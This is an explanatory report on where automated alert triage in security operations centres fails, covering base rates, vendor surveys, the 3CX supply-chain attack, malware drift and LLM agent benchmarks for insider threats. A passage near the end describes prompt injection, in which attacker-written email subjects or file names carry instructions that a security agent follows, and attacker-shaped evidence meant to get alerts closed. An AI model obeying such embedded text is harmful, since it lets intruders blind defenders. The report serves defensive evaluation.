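# Novel situations that defeat automated security agents, and the workload they place on human analysts

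## How alerts are handled, and when a situation counts as new

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that an organisation relies on to detect and respond to attacks on its computer systems. Detection tools send the SOC alerts, which are notices that an event matched a rule or looked unusual. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are usually more than people can read, so software does much of the sorting. It may use fixed rules, a trained classifier or, increasingly, an agent built on a large language model, and it passes the alerts it cannot settle to human analysts. This arrangement is weakest when something happens that nobody prepared the software for. The software may then close a real attack as harmless, or send analysts a case that they have little time to work out.

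### One login, from alert to closure

Suppose a payroll clerk always signs in from Leeds, but at 3:10 one morning her account signs in from Vietnam. The identity system logs the account, time, network address and device. A detection rule compares the country with those of her past logins, finds no match and raises an alert.

The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), the platform that gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation and links related ones. Other tools also feed into it, including endpoint detection and response (EDR), which monitors laptops and servers. The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close the alert or pass it on for deeper work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 publications, describes the usual division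 of staff: Tier 1 analysts do triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats. Escalation means passing a case from software to a person, or from one analyst to a more senior one.

Many SOCs are too small for much of a hierarchy. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) is a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sponsored by the software company Elastic. It found that the typical SOC has ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. Ten people each working forty hours a week can cover about two positions around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

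The analyst on shift needs to know whether the clerk is travelling, whether she has used the device before, and what the account did next. ITWeb's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* shows why later activity matters with the example of a failed login from an odd location, which seems insignificant until a privilege change and a large file transfer follow it. If the clerk's calendar shows a holiday in Hanoi and the device is her work laptop, the analyst closes the alert. If the device is new and someone has just set her mailbox to forward invoices to an outside address, the analyst escalates, and a colleague ends the session, resets the password and works out what the intruder read.

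John Hubbard, writing for SANS, lists the stages as collect, detect, triage, investigate and respond. Because triage comes after detection, an intrusion that triggers no alert never enters the queue, however good the triage is.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

A fixed rule is a condition and an action that an engineer wrote down, such as "if the country is new for this account and the company does not manage the device, open a ticket." A playbook combines such conditions and actions into a script. For example, it might look up the address, close the alert if the address belongs to the company's own remote-access service, and otherwise lock the account. The same input always gives the same result, and anyone can read the rule or script to see why. But rules and playbooks cover only what their authors foresaw, and a playbook locks an account just as quickly when doing so is a mistake.

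Engineers build a classifier from past alerts instead of writing conditions by hand. They turn each alert into a list of numbers, such as the hour, the distance from the last login and the count of earlier logins from that country. They fit a model to past alerts that analysts labelled as attack or harmless, so any mistakes in those labels carry over into the model. Ndichu and colleagues write the filtering task as a function from *d* numbers to one of two outcomes, pass or suppress. In practice, the model usually computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into the outcome.

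A security agent is software built on a language model that chooses its own searches while investigating an alert. The model receives the text of the alert and a set of tools. It writes a query, a tool runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a verdict with its reasons. Dropzone AI's agent investigates suspicious logins by looking up travel in Google Calendar or Microsoft Exchange, and it can message the user through Slack or Microsoft Teams, according to a SANS Institute product briefing. This gives the agent evidence that a classifier's numeric inputs would not include, but an intruder who controls the user's account may be the one who answers the message.

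An agent can investigate the same alert differently on two runs, and its written verdict reads smoothly whether or not it is right. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". A SOC can also use all three methods in sequence, with rules handling alerts first, a classifier ranking those that remain, and an agent investigating the highest-ranked ones.

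### Counting the errors

Automated triage can go wrong in two ways. A missed attack is an attack-related alert that the system closes as harmless. A false escalation is a harmless alert that it sends to a person. Four ratios describe the result:

- **Recall** is the share of attack-related alerts that the system sends to people.
- **Precision** is the share of the alerts it sends to people that really come from attacks.
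- **Base rate** is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks.
- **Investigation load** is the share of all alerts that it sends to analysts.

The table shows how one hypothetical system handles 100,000 alerts at two base rates. In both columns, the system escalates 90% of the attack-related alerts and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related alerts | 1,000 | 10 |
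| Attack-related, sent to analysts | 900 | 9 |
| Missed attacks | 100 | 1 |
| False escalations | 990 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 48% | 0.9% |
| Investigation load | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The software is the same in both columns, yet at the lower base rate an analyst opens about 111 harmless cases for each real one. Ratios like this lead to alert fatigue, a decline in attention and care after long exposure to mostly false alerts. Ndichu and colleagues credit the security researcher Axelsson with formally stating this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy. They also cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The figure may be quite different elsewhere, but it suggests that the situation in the right-hand column can occur in practice.

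Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. If the base rate is 0.01%, meaning that 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, software that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time. A buyer should ask for recall and precision, and for the base rate at which the seller measured them. Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed attacks are among the closed alerts.

### How many alerts, and how many nobody investigates

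Surveys suggest that analysts leave some escalated alerts unopened, although the table above assumes that someone opens every one. Companies that sell AI to SOCs paid for most of these surveys, and the figures are self-reported and unaudited.

Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners in North America, according to CIO Dive and TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Prophet Security, which sells an AI triage system, ran surveys in 2025 and 2026. The first covered 282 security leaders, mostly in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*. Prophet's marketing director summarised that survey in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) and the second, which had 250 respondents, in *State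 of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). Vectra AI, another vendor, surveyed 1,450 security professionals, according to Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*.

| Survey and vendor behind it | Alerts per day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, 2025 figures | 2,992 (down from 3,832 in 2024) | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | mean 960; 3,181 at firms with 20,000 or more staff | 40% |
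| Ponemon Institute for Crogl, 2026 | mean 4,330 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | median about 100; mean near 1,000 | mean 28%; median 22% |

*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November on another vendor survey, from Dropzone AI. The survey put the share of alerts never investigated or validated at 55%, and only 2% of organisations claimed to investigate every alert fully.

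Part of the spread arises because a few very large organisations pull the mean far above the typical case, which is why Prophet's 2026 median is a tenth of its mean. Differences in what the surveys mean by "investigate" probably account for more of it. TechSpective says seven staff handle the 4,330 daily alerts in the Crogl survey. If they investigate 37% of them, each person gets through about 229 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet's 2026 respondents put a thorough investigation at 75 minutes on average, so the two surveys must be describing different activities.

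Some published figures are even less well supported. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, cites the SANS 2025 survey for the claim that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but Crowley's published report of that survey does not contain that number. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) draws on 25 million actual alerts, and its average of 450,000 a year per organisation, about 1,230 a day, is close to Prophet's mean. Its headline claim of 54 missed threats a year is less reliable, because the article bases it on 1% of 450,000, which is actually 4,500, and the 1% was a share of confirmed incidents, not of alerts.

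The figures support only a rough range. Companies receive from about a hundred to several thousand alerts a day, and between a quarter and two-thirds of those are never investigated. The true load is higher, since 57% of companies in Prophet's 2025 survey suppressed detection rules to reduce the number of alerts. It is therefore often fair to compare automated triage with no investigation. That is a low standard, but ignoring alerts can do harm. In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material.

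### Adoption by late 2026

Estimates of how many SOCs had handed triage to AI depend on how strictly one counts. In Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 practitioners, sponsored by the security vendor Horizon3.ai, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. In August Kohgadai reported that 40% were running AI in the SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. The Dropzone survey in November found that 39% had AI in full production. Figures were higher when the questions were looser. In the Crogl survey, 57% of the organisations with a SOC had deployed AI there, and 95% of Vectra's respondents used AI agents or assistants to some extent, although AI handled only 17% of their workload on average.

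So about two in five SOCs regularly used AI, and fewer may have used it for triage, since the SANS question covered all kinds of AI. The surveys do not establish a trend. Prophet's figure for "some form of AI" in triage and investigation was 55% in 2025, and a fall to 40% a year later almost certainly reflects a different question or sample.

Among AI users in Prophet's 2026 survey, 57% required a human to review every verdict before closure, and none gave the software full autonomy. When every verdict needs review, the agent can shorten the work on each alert, but it does not reduce the number of alerts a person must look at. Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, similarly reports that, according to the vendor ExtraHop, 68% of detections still needed manual work to resolve.

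### New to whom?

A situation is novel to a system if it is unlike the events its makers used to build, train or tune that system. The technical term is out-of-distribution. Novelty therefore depends on the system. Suppose the clerk's firm opens an office in Hanoi on Monday. Logins from Vietnam will not surprise anyone who read the announcement, but they are new to a rule with a fixed list of countries and to a classifier whose training data held three Vietnamese logins, all of them attacks. An agent that can search the company's internal news may find the explanation if it runs that search. Attacks can be novel in the same way. A technique that specialists have known for ten years is novel to a classifier if its training set contained no example of it.

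Whether a situation counts as new also changes over time. Retraining can make an unfamiliar case familiar, while concept drift, the gradual change in what attacks or normal activity look like, makes a once well-fitted detector less accurate. Engineers can inspect a classifier's training data, but it is harder to tell what is new to an agent, because nobody can list everything in the text that trained the underlying model, and much of what matters in an investigation is local knowledge that was never in that text.

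Not all unfamiliar events are attacks. A new office in Hanoi, for example, might produce two hundred harmless alerts before lunch. If the software escalates them all, it overwhelms the analysts. If an engineer silences them by setting the software to trust all activity from Vietnam, it will also trust an intruder working from there. Because attacks are rare among alerts, most unfamiliar events are probably harmless, so unfamiliarity is a poor indicator of an attack. A new attack can also look ordinary in every feature that the system records.

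When a case is unfamiliar, a rule set can show it because no rule matches, and the designer has chosen what happens next, but a plain classifier often gives no such sign. One common kind of classifier adds up weighted features into a total *z* and converts it to a probability of attack, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose each earlier login by an account lowers *z* by 0.02, because the long-established accounts in training were mostly safe, and no account in training had more than 500 logins. Login history could then subtract at most 10 in training, which strong evidence of an attack could outweigh. If an intruder steals an account that a backup program has used 40,000 times, history subtracts 800, and *p* is effectively zero whatever else the intruder does. Nothing in that output shows that the account is far outside the training data.

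Nick Mitropoulos, a SANS instructor quoted in Crowley's 2026 report, warns that a model trained on known threat patterns will be "most confident precisely where it is most deceived", but this isn't always true. A classifier built from decision trees, for example, treats 40,000 logins much as it treats 500, because its output stops changing beyond the last split it learned. But tree-based or not, such a classifier scores a case only by which known class it resembles more, so a case that resembles neither still gets a score. An agent can at least write that it found nothing to explain a login, but its operators have to test whether it does so when it should.

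## List the situations the automation cannot settle

The people who run a SOC can list the kinds of situation in which their software lacks the evidence to decide, even though they cannot list future attacks. One intrusion can belong to several of the seven kinds described here. Each kind tends to end in one of three failures: no tool raises an alert, so triage never begins; the software or an analyst wrongly closes an alert; or harmless events set off a flood of false escalations, which uses up hours that analysts needed for other work.

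### Attack techniques with no precedent

Much antivirus software compares files with known malicious ones, so it has nothing to match a new one against and does not flag it. In March 2023, staff at 3CX, which makes software for phone calls over the internet, uploaded the company's desktop app to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The app contained malware. None of the engines flagged it, as the chief executive, Nick Galea, recounted in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Mac malware, pointed out that Apple had also notarised the Mac installer, which meant that Apple had checked it for malware and detected none.

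Few attacks are new in every respect. The 3CX malware was a new file, but it did familiar things once it ran. It pulled further files from GitHub and then downloaded a program that collected system and browser data, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. Tools that watch what programs do could catch it, and several did. A SOC should record what would be new in each situation it lists, because a new file defeats file matching, but new behaviour can defeat behavioural rules as well.

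The first sign that a tool has missed a threat usually comes from another source, such as another company's incident report or a single alert from one product while the others show nothing. That alert is easy to dismiss because the other products outnumber it, but if they all rely on matching known files, their lack of alerts counts as only one piece of evidence.

### Malware families that drift

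A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or ancestry. Its developers fix faults, add functions and disguise the code by packing or encrypting it. Even a new compiler changes the finished file. A classifier trained on last year's versions then starts to mistake current ones for harmless programs. This form of concept drift leads mostly to wrong closures.

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, measured how unevenly concept drift affects malware families. They took the six largest families in EMBER2024, a research collection of malicious and harmless files, and trained decision trees to tell each family from harmless Windows programs. They divided the files into two-month windows, trained a new tree on each window and tested it on the next, so no tree was more than a few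 months old. Accuracy settled around 98% for four of the families. For a fifth, wacatac, accuracy dropped to 60% in the middle of the year. Guessing would have scored 50% if half the test files were malicious.

The trees were deliberately small, with at most six checks per file and 10 of the 2,568 available features, so a commercial detector may well hold up better. But the uneven results suggest that anyone who retrains on a fixed schedule and watches one overall number could miss a failing detector. A plain average over those five families would still have been about 90% when the detector for wacatac was close to useless.

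Drift is hard to detect as it happens because measuring accuracy requires true labels, which in malware work often arrive long after the file. Kalný and colleagues tested a way to notice drift earlier by comparing the rules that successive trees learn, but no measure they tried worked for every family. Not every family drifts noticeably, either. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia that found no significant drift, though it covered few families and only features that can be read without running the file.

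When a known malware family changes, fresh samples may be enough to repair its detector. When a family is entirely new, someone must first recognise that the samples belong together and are malicious, and this is usually a malware researcher outside the SOC.

### Trusted software and valid accounts

A digital signature on a program shows that someone with the maker's signing key approved that exact file. A correct password and second login factor show that someone has the user's credentials. Neither check rules out an intruder, yet both are natural reasons to close an alert. The 3CX compromise shows how much an attacker can do with valid signatures and credentials.

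The compromise of 3CX's network began in 2022 on an employee's personal computer, according to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, which summarises the findings of Mandiant, the firm 3CX hired to investigate. The employee installed X_TRADER, a trading program, from its maker's website. The maker had reportedly retired the program in 2020 but left the download available. The installer had a valid signature but contained malware that gave the intruders full control of the computer. Mandiant assesses that they then stole the employee's work credentials from the computer. Two days later, they used those credentials to enter 3CX's network through its remote-access VPN.

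That login is the earliest trace of the intrusion in 3CX's environment. The company's tools probably didn't record what happened on a private computer, so anyone triaging the login would have seen an employee connecting with the right password. The intruders collected more credentials as they moved through the network and eventually reached the systems where 3CX built its Windows and Mac apps. 3CX then distributed their malware to customers in validly signed software. Mandiant attributed the operation, with high confidence, to a group with ties to North Korea.

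The alerts about the app were correct from the start. The endpoint security vendor SentinelOne saw a spike in behavioural detections from 22 March 2023, and its product blocked and quarantined the altered installers by default. The same day, customers began discussing online what they believed were false positives, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. TechTarget reported that moderators on 3CX's forum appeared to blame SentinelOne and sent customers there for help. Galea said that security products had flagged the app often before, so "we didn't take it that seriously", and that the clean VirusTotal result had settled the matter. 3CX changed course only on 29 March, when the security firm CrowdStrike reported malicious activity from the app, and then told customers to uninstall it.

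By then, ReversingLabs reported, many organisations and providers that run security for others had made the same mistake, judging the warnings false and putting the app on their lists of permitted software. Fortinet gave a similar account and called the exceptions "poorly scoped". Neither gave a count, and both sell security products. An exception does more damage than wrongly closing one alert because it also silences later alerts. Fortinet noted that affected machines showed further suspicious behaviour almost a week after the first detections. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* told 3CX users never to make exceptions for alerts about the app injecting code into other processes, whichever product raised them.

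Acting on the alert could disrupt a business. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes a support ticket from a customer whose call centre had gone a day without calls because Palo Alto's product was blocking the app. The source is marketing for that product, but a manager in that position would understandably want the app unblocked.

Accounts of the case differ on some points. In its incident notice, 3CX dated the first reports to 29 March, omitting the week of alerts that Galea acknowledged. In its first advisory, the company blamed a bundled software library and denied that its development environment had been directly breached, but Mandiant later found that the attackers had compromised both the Windows and Mac build systems. The extent of the harm is also unclear. Galea thought that hundreds of thousands had probably downloaded the infected update, while 3CX said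 that the files had lain dormant on the vast majority of systems. Mandiant could not say how many downloads there had been, according to CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain*.

In triage, people overruled a behavioural alert with checks that could not have caught this attack. The app had a valid signature because the attackers had tampered with it before it was signed, and the scan was clean because the malware was new. A security agent investigating the same alert on 25 March might well have gathered the same facts, found a forum thread where customers called the alert a false alarm, and written a persuasive case for closing it. None of this evidence would have shown whether 3CX meant its app to behave that way. 3CX's build engineers could have investigated that, as could an analyst able to reverse-engineer the program. Until one of them had done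 so, the alert should have been labelled "unresolved".

### Harmless change

Behavioural tools do raise false alarms about legitimate software, which is partly why the 3CX alerts were so easy to dismiss. In the same week, Microsoft Defender classified many links to Zoom meetings as malicious, which Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, called a genuine false alarm. A customer described a more routine example on the support forum of the software company ManageEngine, in a post titled *Has something changed with the Desktop Central Agent Service regarding patch mgmt*. The customer reported that updates were setting off SentinelOne, whose behavioural engine had flagged several of the update tool's own program files. One forum post is thin evidence, and the customer was still looking for the cause, but most SOC analysts will recognise the situation.

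The new office in Hanoi was a small change, and larger ones can produce many more alerts. Suppose the payroll clerk's firm buys a competitor and moves its 600 staff onto the firm's login system over a weekend. On Monday morning, all 600 sign in from devices that are new to the system. If each login raises one alert and each alert takes five minutes to review, the analysts have 50 hours of work by midday, and one stolen account among the 600 would look much like the rest. A merger also brings in a network that the firm's classifier was not trained on, and Ndichu and colleagues list performance across different environments as a persistent gap in research on alert screening.

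Analysts can recognise this kind of flood because the alerts start together, involve the same program, office or group of users, and coincide with an entry in the IT department's change calendar. Whoever scheduled the change can usually explain the alerts in one phone call.

But a harmful update to trusted software can look like a routine one. The altered 3CX app reached many machines as a routine release, and an IT department that checked its change calendar might have found the update listed there. A change record can explain why a new program is running, because it shows that someone intended to install it. If the program starts injecting code into other processes, only its maker can explain that behavior.

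### Missing, late or mislabelled logs

An empty search result can mean either that nothing happened or that nothing recorded it, and the result alone doesn't show which. Agents that treat an empty search as proof of safety will close alerts about real attacks whenever a log source is down. The problem is worst when the sign of an attack is missing activity. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), a test of how well language models detect insider threats, describes a "ghost login", in which someone signs in successfully and then sends no messages, opens no tickets and writes no email. To find one, the software must check that no activity followed the login. If the chat and email logs arrive six hours late, every ordinary morning login will look like a ghost login, and the delay will flood the SOC with false alarms rather than hide an attack.

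Software can also miss an attack in complete records if the evidence is split between people or time periods that it reviews separately. If an intruder phones an employee and talks her into giving up a login, the sign-in that follows is recorded under her name, so software that reviews one person at a time will not include it when reviewing the intruder. Flynt's triage stage processes logs in seven-day windows, so if an employee copies files on the last day of one window and compresses them on the first day of the next, neither window contains the whole sequence.

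Timestamps are often unreliable too. Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10% of their malware samples because the creation date inside the file did not fit the date of its first submission to VirusTotal. Some files had creation dates later than their submission dates. A SOC cannot ignore suspicious files with inconsistent dates, as the researchers could.

A more ordinary labeling error is to mark an alert as a false positive when the investigation never reached an answer. In another thread on 3CX's forum, *False positive EDR System Alert*, a customer's ESET antivirus software had flagged the desktop app. 3CX support asked for details, which the customer did not supply. Support then marked the report a false positive "as no updates have been received" and because nobody else had reported anything similar. The alert may well have been false, but support had not confirmed that. If a SOC closes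 alerts this way and later trains a classifier on the closures, the classifier learns to treat unresolved alerts as harmless. A separate label for unresolved cases would keep them out of the training data.

Signs of bad logs appear mostly in the logging system, not in the alerts. For example, a source that normally sends 40,000 records an hour sends 300, or the delay between an event and the arrival of its record starts to grow. The engineers who run log collection can see these signs, but that doesn't help unless the signs also reach the triage software or the analyst reading its verdict.

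### Facts that no log holds

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, through malice or carelessness. File logs can record that an employee copied 60 documents at eleven at night, but not whether her manager had asked for them by morning, whether she has accepted a job with a competitor, or whether she was the person using her account. Rules and classifiers do not receive these facts as input, and an agent can learn them only from written records or by asking the right person.

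OrgForge-IT tests an easier version of the problem, in which the necessary evidence exists but is scattered. Jeffrey Flynt, an independent researcher, simulated 51 days at a company. A conventional program generated every fact, such as who logged in and from where, and language models only wrote the messages and emails, so the records could not contradict one another. Of the 2,904 records that the tested models could read, 106 (3.7%) belonged to the three insiders, a far higher share than most SOCs can expect.

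The three insiders leave different signs. Jordan is careless and puts a password or key into shared code. Tasha is disgruntled, writes sour messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' tickets. Jax is malicious. Over successive days, he copies files to a folder, compresses them and moves the archive to cloud storage or a removable drive. He also tricks a colleague, Chris, over the phone and gets into Chris's account.

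Flynt ran ten language models through the same three steps. Each model first reviewed records from before anyone misbehaved, which showed how many innocent people it would flag. It then read the later records in seven-day windows and escalated anyone who showed at least two separate warning signals. Finally, it received the full history of each escalated person and gave a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat.

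The two-signal rule excluded Jordan whatever the model's ability, because his case consists of a single event. A separate scan for exposed credentials can catch people like him, but Flynt left it out of the main ranking. The ranking therefore covers only two insiders, and all ten models found both. Flynt scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Devstral 2 123B and Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.0. The other eight scored 0.80, which is what a model gets for two correct accusations and one wrong one (precision 2/3, recall 1).

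All eight wrongly marked Chris as suspicious. Seventeen minutes after Jax's call, someone signed in to Chris's account from a Mac on a home internet connection, using a one-time code. Chris normally signed in from a phone by approving a prompt on it, and he continued his ordinary work from his own devices that day. The two best models concluded that a second person was using the account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned Chris's normal logins in its verdict but still marked him suspicious.

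The final scores also don't reflect a large difference in how much work the models would create for analysts. In the quiet period before the misconduct, most models flagged about one of the 48 innocent employees. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, but its final score was 0.80, the same as the others.

The gap between the two groups is one judgement about one person in one simulated company, so it is weak evidence of how often any of these models would blame a victim elsewhere. Parts of the test were also made easier by links that few real logs contain. The record of the sign-in to Chris's account had a field linking it to the phone call, and the record of Jax's final file transfer had one pointing back to the day he began copying. But the scoring was harsh in that it had no verdict for a victim. DeepSeek v3.2 correctly labelled Chris a victim of social engineering but also marked him suspicious, which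 counted as an error. A real SOC would want Chris's account escalated, because an intruder was in it and would stay there if the case were closed with a bare "innocent".

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. When Flynt rewrote them as ordinary prose, without the list of behaviours to look for, Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer received credit for detecting the phone trick. This was partly because the scoring program accepted only exact names from the list. It also marked Opus as having missed the trick, although Opus had written that Chris was the victim.

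Older tests may make insider detection look easier than it is. Flynt cites Chimera, another simulated dataset, on which existing detection methods averaged an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.99 on CERT, the field's long-standing benchmark. CERT has no login-service records or social engineering, so a vendor's high score on it doesn't show whether its product would detect a case like Chris's.

In insider cases, the software can close an alert about a real theft because the employee had permission to open the files, or flag an employee who was doing what his manager had asked. The usual sign of such an error is a verdict that depends on a person's motive but is supported only by logs. A manager, the personnel department or the account's owner may be able to supply the missing information. For example, someone could have called Chris and asked whether he had used a Mac that day.

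### Input that an attacker has shaped

Jax's case also shows that the subject of an investigation can control some of the evidence. In Flynt's simulation, his messages were deliberately neutral so that they would not give him away as Tasha's sour ones did. GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder detected the change in Tasha's tone but missed the signal in Jax's. They still identified him because he could not disguise the file copying or the odd logins in the same way.

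Mandiant found that the 3CX intruders had similarly disguised one of their network tools by naming it MsMpEng.exe, after the main program of Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows. Anyone skimming a list of running programs would probably pass over it. The disguise was imperfect because the file was in a Windows system folder where Microsoft does not install the real program.

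Security agents are also vulnerable because outsiders write much of the text they read, including email subjects, file names and web requests. That text may contain instructions that the model follows as if its operator had written them, an attack known as prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating language-model tools for a SOC measure their resistance to prompt injection, and they list robustness against deliberate deception among the field's persistent gaps. They also note that analysts worn down by false alarms write blanket suppression rules, creating blind spots in which a capable attacker can operate.

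Deception of this kind usually aims to get an alert closed wrongly, and the resulting verdict may look better supported than most. The deception shows when something the attacker wrote conflicts with something the attacker could not easily change, such as a familiar program name paired with an unfamiliar file location. Engineers who know what the genuine program or message looks like are best placed to spot the conflict, but they need at least one source of records that the attacker cannot edit.

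### The inventory in brief

A SOC can replace the general entries in this table with its own systems and with named people who can answer at short notice.

| Kind of situation | Usual failure | Visible sign | Who holds the missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack technique with no precedent | Silence | One tool raises an alert while the others show nothing, or another company reports an incident | Outside researchers; other victims |
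| Malware family that drifts | Wrong closure | Accuracy falls for one family once true labels arrive | Malware analysts with recent samples |
| Trusted software or valid account | Wrong closure, then silence if someone adds an exception | A signed program or known user behaves in a new way | The software's maker; the account's owner |
| Harmless change | Flood of false escalations | Many similar alerts begin together and match a planned change | The IT staff who made the change |
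| Missing, late or mislabelled logs | Wrong closure; sometimes a flood | A source sends fewer records, or records arrive late | Engineers who run log collection |
| Facts that no log holds | Wrong closure, or accusation of an innocent person | The verdict depends on motive or permission, with only logs in support | Managers, personnel staff and the person concerned |
| Input shaped by an attacker | Wrong closure | A name or message conflicts with a record that the attacker could not edit | Engineers who know the genuine item |

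## Test how the system fails before relying on it

A list of situations that an agent will find difficult is mostly guesswork until someone runs the agent on them. Published scores can't replace this step, because most come from tests that are easier than the job.

### Building an honest test

Suppose a SOC has a year of labelled alerts and wants to train a classifier on 80% of them and test it on the rest. If an engineer picks the 80% at random, about 320 of the 400 alerts from a March phishing campaign will end up in the training set and 80 in the test set. The classifier will do well on those 80 because it was trained on the same campaign. Training on January to September and testing on October to December is closer to the real job, which is to judge new alerts using old ones. Kalný and colleagues split their malware files this way, which revealed the failure on wacatac. The cut-off date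 must also apply to everything else the classifier uses. A list of malicious addresses compiled in December would leak answers into a test on October's alerts.

Splitting the data by date still leaves familiar attacks in both halves, since many intruders use the same methods in October as in May. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar kind of attack, the engineer removes one whole family, such as ransomware, from the training data, trains on the rest and tests on the removed family. She repeats this for every family and reports each result separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one family. A SOC can't do this with a commercial language model because the SOC doesn't control the training text. The closest substitutes are testing on incidents that happened after the model's training data ends and on attacks that a red team (specialists who play the intruder) stages and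 never publishes.

Testers often use equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, because attacks are scarce and labelling is expensive. This doesn't distort recall, but it inflates precision. If *r* is recall, *f* is the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates and *b* is the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The hypothetical system whose precision was 0.9% at a base rate of 0.01% would reach 98.9% on a balanced test. A tester who can't reproduce the real proportions in a test can measure *r* and *f* separately, then use the formula to calculate precision at the SOC's own base rate.

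Results from small tests can also be due to luck. If a system escalates none of *n* harmless alerts, its true false-escalation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A system that escalates none of 1,000 harmless alerts could therefore still escalate up to about 300 in every 100,000. Similarly, a system that catches all 20 attacks in a test may still miss about one in seven.

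An agent under test should start from the alert and find the rest of the evidence itself, because anyone who picks out the relevant logs for it has already done much of the investigation. The wording of a question can also give away the answer. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a benchmark called SIABench using questions from training sites for analysts. One question, about which address was responsible for the port scan, revealed that there had been a scan, so they rewrote it to ask first whether there was any evidence of one. They also renamed files with telltale names such as "steal.pcap". SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* describes a test from Meta, CyberSOCEval, that turns malware analysis and threat reports into multiple-choice questions, although analysts don't get a list of possible answers.

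### Five ways to organise an agent

ALERT-BENCH requires agents to find their own evidence. To build it, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed a public recording of an enterprise network under attack into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts. An agent received one alert at a time. It could search other alerts by rule, host and time, look up a user or address, count alerts, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert without seeing the labels that showed which alerts came from the attack.

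The recording covers four days, and the test uses a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Of those 225, 126 came from the intruder's search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from scanning WordPress, a common website program, for weaknesses. Three came from scans for other services, and two from the use of sudo, a command that runs programs with administrator rights.

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The counts in the table follow from their published rates.

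| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
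| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach did best and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments a model processes), at about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification, which did worst, used about 33,000.

Direct-Prompt made only one false escalation, but 18% of the alerts in this test were real. If the same error rates held in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real, Direct-Prompt would send analysts about six real cases and 98 false ones for every 100,000 alerts. Chain-of-Verification would send them three real cases and about 6,750 false ones. These projections are rough, especially for Direct-Prompt, because one error is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

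### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues used a program to analyze the records of all 6,235 investigations and found that empty searches often preceded a wrong closure. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Even with complete logs, a search can return nothing because it specified the wrong host or covered too short a period. None of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched enough before closing the alert.

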